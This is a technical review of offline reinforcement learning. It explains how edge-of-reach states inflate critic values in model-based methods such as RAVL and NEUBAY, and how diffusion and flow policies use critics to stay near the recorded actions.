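Suppose staying in B gives a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. All other rewards are 0, so the true value of D is 0. The critic has never trained on D and extrapolates a value of 150. Moving right from C then gets a target of 0.99 × 150 = 148.5, and moving right from B gets 147. That is more than the 100 for staying, so the policy leaves B for D. Because the network shares weights between similar states, raising the value of C tends to raise the value of D, so the next target is higher and the estimates can grow without limit.

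This is another form of the missing-action problem in model-free training. In model rollouts, the current policy chooses the actions on both sides of the update, so the actions match, but the next state can be missing from training. Sims and colleagues prove that an error of ε at the last state of a k-step rollout adds γ^(k−t)·ε to the estimate at step t, so at γ = 0.99 about 95% of the error reaches the start of a five-step rollout.

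MBPO can use equally short rollouts online because an agent that heads for D adds D to the pool of starting states, and the next rollouts correct the estimate. Offline, the pool is fixed, so the estimate isn't corrected this way.

### Evidence that these states cause the collapse

The rewards that policies collect in the learned model support this explanation. On Walker2d medium-expert with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values rose above 10^10. If model errors were responsible in the way the older papers describe, the policy would have to collect an imagined reward of about 10^8 at every step, given γ = 0.99. Its rewards in the model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the real environment. On HalfCheetah medium they averaged 4.89 against a true 5.01, and on Hopper medium-replay 2.37 against 2.44. With rewards below 10, no policy can be worth more than 1,000, so the rest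 of the 10^10 must come from bootstrapping. This rules out model error as the source of the explosion in values, though a model that wrongly predicts a safe landing could still lead the policy to the wrong states.

The second piece of evidence is a controlled test in a simple environment where the model is exact by construction. The agent moves on a plane, and each action is added to its position. It starts inside a small square, episodes last 30 steps, and rollouts last 10. Performance rose for the first 25 epochs of training. The policy then began to move toward places it had never visited. After about 160 epochs, it was reaching edge-of-reach states and performance had collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

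Sims and colleagues then repeated the run, changing only the critic's values at edge-of-reach states, which they replaced with the correct ones. These were just 0.4% of the states in training, but correcting them restored learning completely. This cannot be done in practice because the correct values are unknown, but it shows that leaving a tiny fraction of states uncorrected is enough to ruin a policy.

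### RAVL: the lowest of several critics

The practical remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the penalty on the model and puts the pessimism into the critic. It trains N critics, usually ten, and computes every target from the lowest of their estimates:

Q_n(s,a) ← r + γ · min over i of Q_i(s′, π(s′))

The critics' estimates are close together where training data has corrected them and spread out where they extrapolate. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54σ below the true value (the highest is too high by the same amount). At C, with σ = 1, taking the lowest reduces the value by 1.5. At D, where the estimates might scatter around 150 with σ = 60, it reduces the value by about 92, to 58. Moving right from B is then worth about 57, less than the 100 for staying, so the policy stays. Taking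 the lowest estimate fails if all ten critics make the same mistake at D, just as MOPO fails when all its models make the same mistake. RAVL therefore adds a term to the loss that pushes the critics to differ from one another.

RAVL borrows both parts from EDAC, a model-free method, but they have a different effect because the critics train on different data. EDAC trains its critics on recorded actions, so their estimates disagree wherever the policy departs from the behaviour policy. RAVL trains them on the policy's own rollouts, so they disagree mainly at states that the rollouts reach only at the end, and the policy can act quite differently from the recorded data before then. This freedom seems to help on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data, where RAVL scores 78.7 and 74.9 against EDAC's 65.9 and 61.3. EDAC does better on the medium data for Hopper and Walker2d.

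With a learned model, RAVL scores a little below MOBILE on average. With a perfect model, it works on all nine datasets, as the table above shows, although Sims and colleagues retuned it for that test. On Walker2d medium-expert, the weight on the term that keeps the critics different had to be raised from 1 to 200. No retuning could have made MOBILE work with a perfect model, because its λ multiplies a penalty that is then zero.

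If edge-of-reach states are the real problem, the success of the older penalties needs another explanation. Sims and colleagues suggest that they work by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, which is also where edge-of-reach states lie, so penalising uncertainty tends to penalise those states too. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance among RAVL's critics was 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These correlations are modest and would be weak support on their own. Most of the support comes from the true-dynamics experiment, where losing the penalty is the only change that should have hurt performance.

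Sims and colleagues acknowledge one main limitation: dynamics models for the standard benchmarks are highly accurate. Edge-of-reach effects dominate there, but other environments could combine them with model error. Their experiments on controlling a robot from camera images, which are much harder to model, may be an example. They kept the penalty on model uncertainty alongside RAVL in those experiments because removing it lowered the score. The combination averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method they started from, a gain well within the variation between runs.

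### Longer rollouts in place of a penalty

RAVL keeps rollouts short and fixes the critic. The other option is to lengthen the rollouts so that the critic's estimate at the last state matters less. Ni, Derman and colleagues do this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, does not penalize uncertain actions.

Consider a rollout of H imagined steps with rewards r₀, r₁ and so on. Applying the Bellman update backwards from the last step to the first gives this target for the starting state and action:

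r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H · Q(s_H, π(s_H))

All the terms except the last are rewards predicted by the model. The last term is the critic's estimate at the state where the rollout stops, which may be an edge-of-reach state, and the factor γ^H shrinks it. If that estimate is wrong by ε, and each update along the way leaves an error of at most δ, the error at the start of the rollout is at most

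δ(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) + γ^H·ε

The table works this out for γ = 0.99, ε = 100 and δ = 0.1.

| Rollout length H | Weight on the last estimate, γ^H | Largest possible error at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 95.6 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 57.3 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 16.9 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 10.5 |

Lengthening the rollout from one step to five, the usual range in this literature, barely reduces the error, while several hundred steps remove most of it. But the bound compares the critic with the policy's value inside the model, so it leaves out the model's mistakes. A longer rollout relies more on the model and less on the critic, so it helps only if the predicted rewards are more reliable than the critic's estimate.

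The same arithmetic applies to MOReL, which used rollouts of up to 500 steps. At 500 steps, the weight on the final value estimate is below 0.01, and MOReL's HALT state also cuts off bootstrapping in uncertain regions. The collapse that Sims and colleagues found under a perfect model therefore may not occur in MOReL as originally run.

### Why drop pessimism at all?

RAVL shows that pessimism in the critic is enough on the benchmarks, so a method without pessimism needs another justification. Ni and colleagues offer one using a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Arm 0 pays out half the time. The dataset holds ten episodes of 100 pulls, all on arm 0, so it contains no information about arm 1.

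An ensemble trained on this data predicts a reward of about 0.5 for arm 0, and its uncertainty about arm 1 is about ten times as large. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always pulls arm 0. NEUBAY's agent instead maximises its average return over the ensemble, treating each member as a possible version of the world. Some members predict that arm 1 is better and others predict that it is worse. An agent that remembers its own results can try arm 1 a few times and then settle on whichever arm gives more reward.

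Suppose the agent tries arm 1 ten times in an episode of 100 pulls and then sticks with the better arm. If arm 1 gives a reward 99% of the time, the agent collects about 99 rewards, compared with 50 for the cautious agent. If arm 1 gives a reward 1% of the time, the agent collects about 45, 5 fewer than the cautious agent. Exploring therefore risks a small loss for a large possible gain, provided that the agent may explore after deployment and that a bad pull does no lasting harm. A hospital might meet neither condition, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical. The argument is strongest when the data is poor. If the logs already contain good actions, there is less to discover and exploration mostly loses reward.

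### How NEUBAY keeps long rollouts usable

Scaling this up to a robot requires rollouts of hundreds of steps, and NEUBAY relies on four design choices to keep the model's errors from dominating them.

NEUBAY stops a rollout as soon as the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions exceeds a threshold, which is set at a chosen quantile ζ of the standard deviations for the recorded state-action pairs. With ζ = 0.9, a tenth of the recorded pairs lie above the threshold, so a rollout whose steps resembled the data would last about ten steps. With ζ = 1.0, the setting used in the main experiments, a rollout stops only when the standard deviation is higher than for any recorded pair. The critic still estimates the value at the stopping point, so the policy isn't directly penalized for stopping early, as it is in MOReL's HALT state.

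Earlier methods also cut rollouts at an uncertainty threshold, but to keep them short. The offline methods TATU and MOPP allowed at most 5 and 16 steps, respectively. Zymla and colleagues instead truncate rollouts to avoid wasting computation while the model is training. NEUBAY has no cap except the length of an episode, and its rollouts are far longer than usual. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

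**Layer normalisation** rescales a network's internal features to a fixed length before the final layer. The model predicts the change from one state to the next, so fixed-length features limit how large that change can be. Over H steps the predicted state can drift by at most H times that limit, whereas without normalisation the drift can grow exponentially. Ni and colleagues trained models on six datasets and tested each on three datasets from the same environment, 18 combinations in all. The worst errors exploded in 16 combinations without layer normalisation, in one example after about ten steps, and in none with it. The limit guarantees only that predictions remain a plausible size, and they can still be wrong.

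NEUBAY trains an ensemble of 128 networks and keeps the best 100, while MOPO kept five. It also draws one network at the start of each rollout and uses it throughout, while MOPO picks a new one at every step. Each network represents a different guess about how the environment works, and a policy can't learn to identify which environment it is in if the environment changes at every step.

The policy and critic are recurrent networks that receive the whole history of the episode, which allows the agent to try something, see the result and adjust. The networks' weights do not change after training.

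### Which parts matter

Ni and colleagues removed or changed these parts one at a time. The table shows the average score over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (ζ = 1.0, no penalty, 100 networks) | 80.1 |
| ζ = 0.999 | 69.6 |
| ζ = 0.99 | 45.1 |
| ζ = 0.9 | 22.5 |
| Every rollout up to 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Every rollout up to 10 steps | 24.8 |
| Every rollout up to 3 steps | 14.8 |
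| Penalty λ = 0.04 | 79.8 |
| Penalty λ = 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Penalty λ = 1 | 73.1 |
| Penalty λ = 5 | 57.4 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 |

Rollout length matters most. At ζ = 0.9, rollouts lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps, as in most earlier work, and the critic's values rose far above the policy's actual returns. Sims and colleagues describe the same failure with a perfect model, and it affects the same robots. With 10-step rollouts and no penalty, NEUBAY scored 98.7 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, 3.2 on Hopper and 4.5 on Walker2d. The corresponding scores under a perfect model were 84.9, 6.1 and 7.7. The pattern hardly changes between the learned model and the perfect one, which is good evidence that short rollouts caused the failure in both experiments.

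A small penalty makes no difference on average, but it can greatly raise or lower the score on individual datasets. At λ = 0.2, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data and fell from 106.4 to 77.9 on Walker2d's. A strong penalty hurts because it can cancel the entire reward, even for ordinary actions. Ni and colleagues scale the penalty so that λ = 5 subtracts 5 from the reward of a state-action pair with average uncertainty, and the true rewards that Sims and colleagues measured were between 2 and 5 per step.

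NEUBAY is also more cautious than its title suggests. Its critic has ten networks and uses the lower value from two chosen at random for each target, a milder version of RAVL's minimum. Ni and colleagues regard this as ordinary protection against overestimation. It helps, since the locomotion average fell to 70.3 when they replaced it with standard SAC. Rollout length matters more, since SAC with ζ = 0.9 averaged 23.6. Real transitions carry far more weight than in MOPO. On most datasets, the best setting gave them at least half the weight in the training loss, and the 5% that MOPO used often did poorly. This keeps the policy near the data, though less directly than a penalty does. The truncation rule also keeps rollouts within the range of uncertainty found in the dataset.

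### Where NEUBAY does well

Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 datasets by how well the behaviour policy performed and how varied its data is. NEUBAY counts as "among the best" on a dataset if no other method's average is significantly higher.

| Datasets | Number | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality (random policies, most Adroit tasks, one AntMaze dataset) | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage (mostly medium-replay and medium-expert) | 7 | 5 |
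| Medium quality, narrow coverage (single medium policies, most of AntMaze) | 15 | 3 |

The bandit example implies an advantage on poor data, but the results only partly support this. NEUBAY is among the best on just under half of the low-quality datasets. Its clearest success is on mixed data from several policies, which is varied enough for the model to predict what a different policy would do. It is weakest on narrow data, where the ensemble has learned little beyond one policy's behavior, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the ensemble represents the remaining possibilities badly. NEUBAY's average over each whole benchmark is slightly below those of the best cautious methods, except on AntMaze, where the gap is large.

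### Where the model itself is the obstacle

Together, the two papers suggest that model error and short rollouts are parts of a single problem. Researchers kept rollouts short because model errors compound, but short rollouts left the critic with unreliable value estimates for states reached only at the end of a rollout. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, these estimates caused most of the performance loss, and a penalty on the model, a minimum over critics or a longer rollout can each control them. Model error still limits how long a rollout can be, which is why 256-step rollouts scored ten points below rollouts that stop when the ensemble disagrees.

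Pessimism and long rollouts can also work together. Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, a method from the same year that penalizes uncertainty and runs rollouts for the full 1,000 steps of an episode. Its long rollouts help most when the penalty is strong, and very long rollouts can lower the score when the penalty is light. Like the rest of the evidence, this suggests that rollouts have to stop before the model becomes inaccurate unless the policy is penalized for uncertainty.

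The locomotion tasks may also make learned models look better than they are. D4RL built these tasks on robots from OpenAI Gym, an older suite of simulated tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with plain SAC in online training on Gym and on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and uses the same physics engine. MBPO consistently beat SAC in Gym, but on six of fifteen DeepMind tasks MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned them. The model's one-step error, as a percentage of the size of the true outcome, settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. It settled above 25% on the six DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% on the hopper tasks among them, which is worse than predicting zero for everything.

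Edge-of-reach states are an unlikely cause there, since an online agent can visit the states whose values its critic overestimates. Model error is a more likely cause, though Barkley and Fridovich-Keil call its link to performance hard to assess. They tried improving the model, reducing overestimation and keeping the networks able to learn, but none of this closed the gap. If robots this similar can differ this much, a result from three Gym robots is weak evidence of how accurate a learned model will be on a new one.

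A moderately better model doesn't guarantee success either. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020), which studies online agents that learn from a mixture of real and imagined data, cites evidence that small model errors can cause large errors in the value function and eventually drown out any useful signal over a long enough trajectory. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) address the tradeoff between biased short rollouts and inaccurate long ones in robot manipulation by using a model that predicts several steps ahead in a single prediction.

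AntMaze is the hardest case for NEUBAY. It averaged 28.8 there, against 64.9 for LEQ, the best model-based method in the comparison, and scored close to zero in both large mazes. In the other four mazes, removing the policy's memory cut NEUBAY's average from 43.2 to 1.3, presumably because the policy has to remember which way the corridors run. Ni and colleagues attribute the failures on AntMaze to the robot's contacts with its surroundings, which are hard to model over long rollouts, and to rewards too rare to guide exploration.

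Penalizing uncertainty made results much worse, with averages between 3 and 12 on the same four mazes depending on the penalty's strength. If model error were the only obstacle, the penalty should have helped. However, a penalty at every step also discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar corridors, so it may have removed what little exploration there was. Neither paper trained a policy in AntMaze with a perfect model, the one experiment that would show whether the failure comes from a bad model or a missing reward.

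## How does a diffusion policy stay near the actions in the data?

A diffusion policy imitates the recorded actions closely, so it needs a way to favour the better ones. The methods below differ in how they use a critic to do this, and in whether the critic ever has to evaluate actions missing from its training data.

### Where a Gaussian policy goes wrong

Most earlier methods use a Gaussian policy, in which a network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each component of the action. Suppose some drivers in the data passed an obstacle on the right and others on the left, so that in one state half of the recorded steering actions lie around +0.8 and half around −0.8, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation √(0.8² + 0.1²), or about 0.81. It peaks at 0, where there is no data and the car would hit the obstacle.

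| Where actions fall | Recorded actions | Fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.3 of either cluster's centre | 99.7% | 36% |
| In the gap between the clusters | 0.1% | 46% |
| Beyond the clusters | 0.1% | 17% |

Almost two thirds of this Gaussian policy's actions are out-of-distribution before any policy improvement. This fraction grows with the number of action dimensions. If each of the eight torques of the AntMaze robot had two clusters like these, only 0.03% of the policy's actions would be near a cluster in all eight.

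Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, built a task around this problem. A car starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward for reaching either one in time, so the best throttle is always +1 or −1. About half of the recorded trajectories end on each side. IQL scored 15.7 and CQL 42.3, while a diffusion-based method scored 100. When Chen and colleagues removed every trajectory that ended on the left, IQL and CQL scored 100, so their Gaussian policies had failed only because the task had two equally good solutions.

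### From noise to an action

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually buries data in noise. Take one recorded action vector a, draw a vector ε of standard normal noise, and mix the two:

a_i = √c_i · a + √(1 − c_i) · ε

The index i counts noise levels from 1 to N, not time steps in the environment. The constant c_i falls from near 1 to near 0, so a_1 is a slightly noisy action and a_N is almost pure noise. The table shows how the action 0.8 changes under the five-level schedule that Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) used on D4RL in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The last row applies Bayes' rule to the two-cluster example.

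| Noise level i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What remains of the action 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Chance that a noisy value of 0.5 came from the right-hand cluster | 97% | 72% | 59% | 54% | 52% |

A network ε_θ receives the noisy action, the state s and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is

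E ‖ε − ε_θ(a_i, s, i)‖²

averaged over recorded pairs (s, a), random noise and random levels. This is ordinary supervised learning, and each update needs only one noise level per recorded action.

To generate an action, the policy starts from pure noise a_N and works down to a_0, which is the action it takes. Writing k_i for c_i/c_(i−1), with c_0 = 1, each step is

a_(i−1) = ( a_i − (1 − k_i)/√(1 − c_i) · ε_θ(a_i, s, i) ) / √k_i + √(1 − k_i) · ξ

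where ξ is fresh noise, left out at the last step. The network reads the state at every step, so the same starting noise leads to different actions in different states.

The last row of the table shows how two clusters emerge. The best noise prediction is an average over all the recorded actions that could have produced a_i. At level 5, a value of 0.5 gives almost no information about which cluster it came from, so the average lies near the middle. By level 1, the cluster is almost certain, and the step moves the sample to about +0.8. Gaussian and diffusion policies both average over the two clusters, but a diffusion policy does so only while the sample is still noisy.

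Flow matching reaches the same result with simpler formulas. It draws a straight line from a noise vector z to a recorded action a, with points x_t = (1 − t)z + ta for t between 0 and 1, and trains a network v(t, s, x_t) to predict the direction a − z. Many such lines cross at any given point, so the network learns their average direction. A flow policy starts at z and follows v in small steps; *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) uses ten. The policy adds no noise along the way, so the state and the starting noise determine the action. Park and colleagues see simplicity as the one clear advantage of flow policies and do not claim that they outperform diffusion policies.

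### The target policy

A diffusion model trained this way copies the behaviour policy, bad actions included. To do better, many methods start from one objective. In each state, choose the policy π that maximises

E over a∼π of Q(s,a) − α · KL(π ‖ β)

Here β(a|s) is the behaviour policy's probability density, and KL(π ‖ β), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/β) over actions drawn from π. It measures how much π differs from β, and α sets the weight of the penalty for that difference.

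The probabilities π(a|s) must sum to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier ν for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero:

Q(s,a) − α log( π(a|s)/β(a|s) ) − α − ν = 0

Solving for π gives the target policy

π*(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/α ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies by β, so π* is zero wherever the behaviour policy is zero, however high the critic's estimate there.

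Suppose the critic values the right-hand cluster at 10 and the left-hand one at 9. With α = 0.5, the right-hand cluster gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight, and the target policy chooses it 88% of the time. With α = 5, it does so 55% of the time. Suppose the critic also wrongly values the action 0 at 15. With α = 0.5, that error multiplies the weight of 0 by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the right-hand cluster. But β is about 40 trillion times lower at 0 than at 0.8, so the target policy almost never chooses 0. The error would outweigh this difference only if α fell below about 0.16. A learned model of β is less exact and may leave more probability in the gap between the clusters.

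Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and infer that a method needs an accurate model of β and a reliable critic. The practical difficulty is that the dataset contains samples from β but none from π*.

### Adding the critic to the training loss

Diffusion-QL, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a single diffusion policy on two terms at once:

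loss = denoising loss − (η / average |Q|) · E[ Q(s, a_0) ]

The action a_0 comes from running the whole denoising chain, and the gradient of Q flows back through all N steps into the network. Dividing by the average size of Q makes η more comparable between datasets, though the chosen values still ranged from 0.005 on kitchen tasks to 4.5 on a large AntMaze dataset. This loss makes the same trade-off as the target policy but is not designed to reproduce its exact formula.

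The critic has to evaluate actions outside the data. Its Bellman target uses an action that the policy generates at s′, and the second term of the policy's loss also evaluates the critic at generated actions. Only the denoising term keeps those actions close to recorded ones, and a large η weakens its effect. Dong, Huang and colleagues also add a value term to a diffusion policy's training, but they change the Bellman update too, pulling each estimate towards the behaviour policy's value for the same action.

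Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 two-dimensional actions drawn from four tight clusters, centred 0.8 above, below, left and right of the origin. A diffusion model with 50 denoising steps reproduced all four clusters. A single Gaussian covered the empty middle. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), the older generative model inside BCQ, found the clusters but also filled the space between them, and with some random seeds it missed a cluster. They then gave each cluster a different average reward. Diffusion-QL learned to choose actions from the best cluster, while BCQ placed most of its actions at four diagonal corners where there was no data. A mixture of several Gaussians could reproduce the clusters, but when trained with the critic it kept some probability on the worse ones.

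An ablation on D4RL separates the generative model from the way the critic enters. The scores are averages over the three medium-expert locomotion datasets.

| Generative model | Cloning only | BCQ's narrow adjustments | Added value term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | 79.9 | 105.1 | 76.6 |
| Diffusion | 85.9 | 106.0 | 106.9 |

Under BCQ, which allows only small changes to the sampled actions, the choice of generative model changes the score by less than a point. With the unconstrained value term, it changes the score by 30 points, mostly because the CVAE version was unreliable on Walker2d. So a precise model of the data seems to matter most when nothing else constrains the policy.

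The number of diffusion steps also affects how closely the policy stays to the data. On the cluster test with rewards, 2 steps left a few actions near regions without data, while 50 steps kept them in the right places. On the locomotion tasks, Wang and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and chose 5 as a compromise between performance and running time.

### Choosing among sampled actions

A simpler approach, best-of-N selection, trains the diffusion model only to copy the data, samples N actions from it, and uses the critic to choose one. Diffusion-QL also uses a version of this, drawing 50 candidates at test time. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran Diffusion-QL with one sample instead of 50, and its average locomotion score fell from 86.3 to 75.6. Its AntMaze score, already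 low in their rerun, hardly changed.

However bad the critic is, using it to choose among N actions sampled from the behaviour model can't move the policy far from that model. The chosen action can fall in a region only if at least one sample does, and the probability of that is at most N times the model's own probability for the region. With 32 samples, no action becomes more than 32 times as likely as under the model, and an action the model can't generate is never chosen. Sampling this way also limits improvement. If 1% of the actions the model generates are good, 32 samples include at least one good action 28% of the time, and 128 samples do so 72% of the time.

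SfBC, short for Selecting from Behavior Candidates, is the method Chen and colleagues tested on the car. It draws 32 candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), which approximates the target policy and approaches it as the number of candidates grows. The critic learns from targets computed backwards along each recorded trajectory:

R_n = r_n + γ · max( R_(n+1), V_(n+1) )

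R_(n+1) is the target already computed for the next recorded step, and V_(n+1) is the critic's average value for the policy's actions there. When the recorded continuation is better, its value passes back without a critic estimate. Otherwise the target depends on the critic's estimates for generated candidate actions, which are near the data if the behaviour model is good.

*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) goes further by training the critic only on recorded actions, exactly as in IQL, and separately training a diffusion model of the behaviour policy. At test time, it draws 32 to 128 actions from the diffusion model and takes the one the critic rates highest. The critic can still overrate an action that lies outside the data, but the mistake leads to one bad action and never enters a Bellman target.

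Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also showed that IQL's V(s) is the average of Q under a reweighted behaviour policy, in which actions valued above V(s) get weight τ and the rest get 1 − τ. In the two-cluster example with τ = 0.9, V(s) is 9.9, and this implicit policy chooses the right-hand cluster 90% of the time and the left-hand one 10%. The original IQL fits a Gaussian to a policy of this kind, so it may again choose actions between the clusters. Sampling candidate actions and reweighting them recovers the implicit policy, though taking the highest-valued candidate scored better in their tests.

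This relies on a behaviour model that rarely samples actions far from the data, because best-of-N selection will choose such an action when the critic overrates it. On simple two-dimensional data, a plain network produced many of these stray samples, and a residual network with layer normalisation produced far fewer.

### Guiding each denoising step

The critic can also steer the denoising itself, so that a single sample comes out already tilted towards high values. This works because the noise prediction doubles as a slope:

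ε_θ(a_i, s, i) ≈ −√(1 − c_i) · ∇ log β_i(a_i|s)

where β_i is the density of behaviour actions after noise of level i. Each step therefore moves the sample towards places where noisy recorded actions are denser. To sample from π*, the policy needs the corresponding slope for π*_i, the density of target-policy actions after the same noise. Lu and colleagues derived it. Noise of level i turns a clean action a into a_i with probability density p(a_i|a), so

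π*_i(a_i|s) ∝ ∫ p(a_i|a) β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α) da = β_i(a_i|s) · E[ exp(Q(s,a)/α) | a_i ]

The expectation runs over the behaviour actions that could have produced a_i. Taking logarithms and slopes,

∇ log π*_i = ∇ log β_i + ∇ log E[ exp(Q(s,a)/α) | a_i ]

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and the second term is the guidance. The guidance depends on which clean actions could have become a_i when noise was added, so it differs at every noise level and equals the gradient of Q/α only at level 0. Exact guidance therefore needs a separate energy (the logarithm in the last term) for each level.

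One earlier shortcut is to train a network to predict the average of Q/α given a_i, which swaps the order of the average and the exponential. For a noisy action midway between the two clusters, the resulting push towards the right-hand cluster is 1.3 times as strong as it should be at α = 0.5 and 5 times as strong at α = 0.1. Another shortcut is to estimate the clean action first and then evaluate the critic there. From the midpoint, the estimate is 0, so the critic is evaluated on an action in the gap even if the diffusion model is perfect.

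QGPO, which Lu and colleagues built on the exact formula, trains one extra network that takes the noise level as an input and estimates the energy at that level. For each state in the dataset, the behaviour model generates a set of actions in advance. Training adds noise to these actions and adjusts the energy network until its relative scores for the noisy actions match the relative sizes of exp(Q/α) for the clean ones. With unlimited data and network capacity, this gives exactly the right guidance. The version used in the experiments normalises the exp(Q/α) weights within each finite set, which makes training more stable but slightly biased.

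The critic learns from the same stored actions. Its target averages Q over the actions generated for s′, giving more weight to higher values, so training never evaluates the critic at a guided action. As with SfBC, the number of critic inputs that lie outside the data depends on the quality of the behaviour model.

### Weighting the denoising loss

Another option is to weight each recorded action's denoising loss by exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), so that the model copies good actions more than bad ones. With a critic trained as in IQL, this method never evaluates an action outside the dataset, and it needs only one sample at test time.

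Despite these advantages, it tends to do worse. Park and colleagues attribute this to a small effective sample size. If (Q − V)/α were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a batch of 256 actions would carry about as much information as 5 equally weighted ones. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues add that a very expressive model can learn to reproduce every training action regardless of its weight. When they weighted IDQL's denoising loss and drew a single action, the policy usually did worse than IDQL and at best matched it. Weighting the loss and choosing the best of 64 samples brought no gain.

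### Distilling the policy into one step

Flow Q-learning (FQL) avoids sending gradients through a long chain of steps, which Park and colleagues found unstable as well as slow. It trains a flow policy only to copy the data, and next to it a separate network μ(s,z) that turns noise into an action in a single step. The one-step network minimises

−Q(s, μ(s,z)) + w · ‖μ(s,z) − flow(s,z)‖²

where flow(s,z) is the action that the flow policy reaches from the same noise in ten steps, and w sets how closely the network must follow it. The Bellman target uses the one-step network's action at s′, so the critic has to evaluate generated actions in both places, as in Diffusion-QL, and only the second term keeps them near the data.

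Park and colleagues compared FQL with three other ways of using the critic, all using the same code and network architecture. Averaged over 50 OGBench tasks, FQL scored 43.8, best-of-N selection 30.2, a value term with gradients through the whole sampling chain 28.6, and weighted cloning 16.0.

The second term measures the distance between actions, not how probable they are. Moving an action from −0.8 to the middle of the gap, where there is no data, gives a penalty of 0.64w, a quarter of the 2.56w penalty for reaching the other cluster. Xia and Sun (2026) criticise the term for this in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In a two-dimensional test, FQL either stayed in its original cluster or passed through low-density regions, depending on the strength of the penalty.

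Their method, FLP, learns a policy over the noise that goes into the flow. It freezes a flow policy trained on the data, runs it backwards to find the noise vector behind every recorded action, and trains a critic on those vectors. The policy is then a Gaussian over noise vectors, and the frozen flow turns its samples into actions. Because the flow is reversible, the divergence from the behaviour policy is the same in either space, and for Gaussians it has an exact formula:

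KL = ½ Σ ( σ² + m² − 1 − log σ² )

Here m and σ are the policy's mean and standard deviation in each dimension. In the two-cluster example, negative noise leads to the left-hand cluster and positive noise to the right-hand one. A Gaussian with mean 0.76 and standard deviation 0.65 therefore produces an action in the right-hand cluster 88% of the time, with a divergence of about 0.43. Reweighting the two clusters to the same proportions would give a divergence of about 0.32, so the convenience of a Gaussian adds only a modest amount. The critic still has to evaluate noise vectors that belong to no recorded action, but the penalty keeps most of them in the range that the data occupies.

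### What each action costs

| Method | Candidates per action | Steps per candidate | Evaluations of the policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| SfBC | 32 | 15 | 480 |
| IDQL | 32 to 128 | 5 | 160 to 640 |
| QGPO | 1 | 15 | 15, plus the energy network at each step |
| Flow Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A graphics processor can handle the candidates in parallel, so the delay before each action depends mostly on the number of steps. Wang and colleagues estimate that a five-step policy is four to five times slower than a one-step network, which may be too slow for systems that must react quickly. FLP also uses best-of-N selection, but its critic scores the noise vectors directly, so the flow runs only for the highest-scoring one.

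Hansen-Estruch and colleagues list training times of 20 minutes for IQL, 60 for IDQL, 80 for CQL, 240 for Diffusion-QL and 785 for SfBC. These figures are rough, because some come from other papers and Wang and colleagues describe Diffusion-QL's training time as similar to CQL's. IDQL trains quickly because its critic updates don't require sampling actions from the diffusion model.

Flow Q-learning avoids the computation of stepwise generation only in the finished policy, although *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits it with avoiding that computation entirely. During training, every update still runs the ten-step flow to produce the action that the one-step network should imitate. Even so, Park and colleagues measured flow Q-learning as only slightly slower than methods with Gaussian policies.

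Newer work tries to shorten the denoising chain. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates actions in one step without sending gradients back through such a chain. In *Mean Flow Policy Optimization*, Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026) study agents that can collect their own data and report that most diffusion methods need 10 to 20 steps. They train the network to predict the average velocity over an interval instead of the velocity at a single moment, so that a few long steps can replace many short ones.

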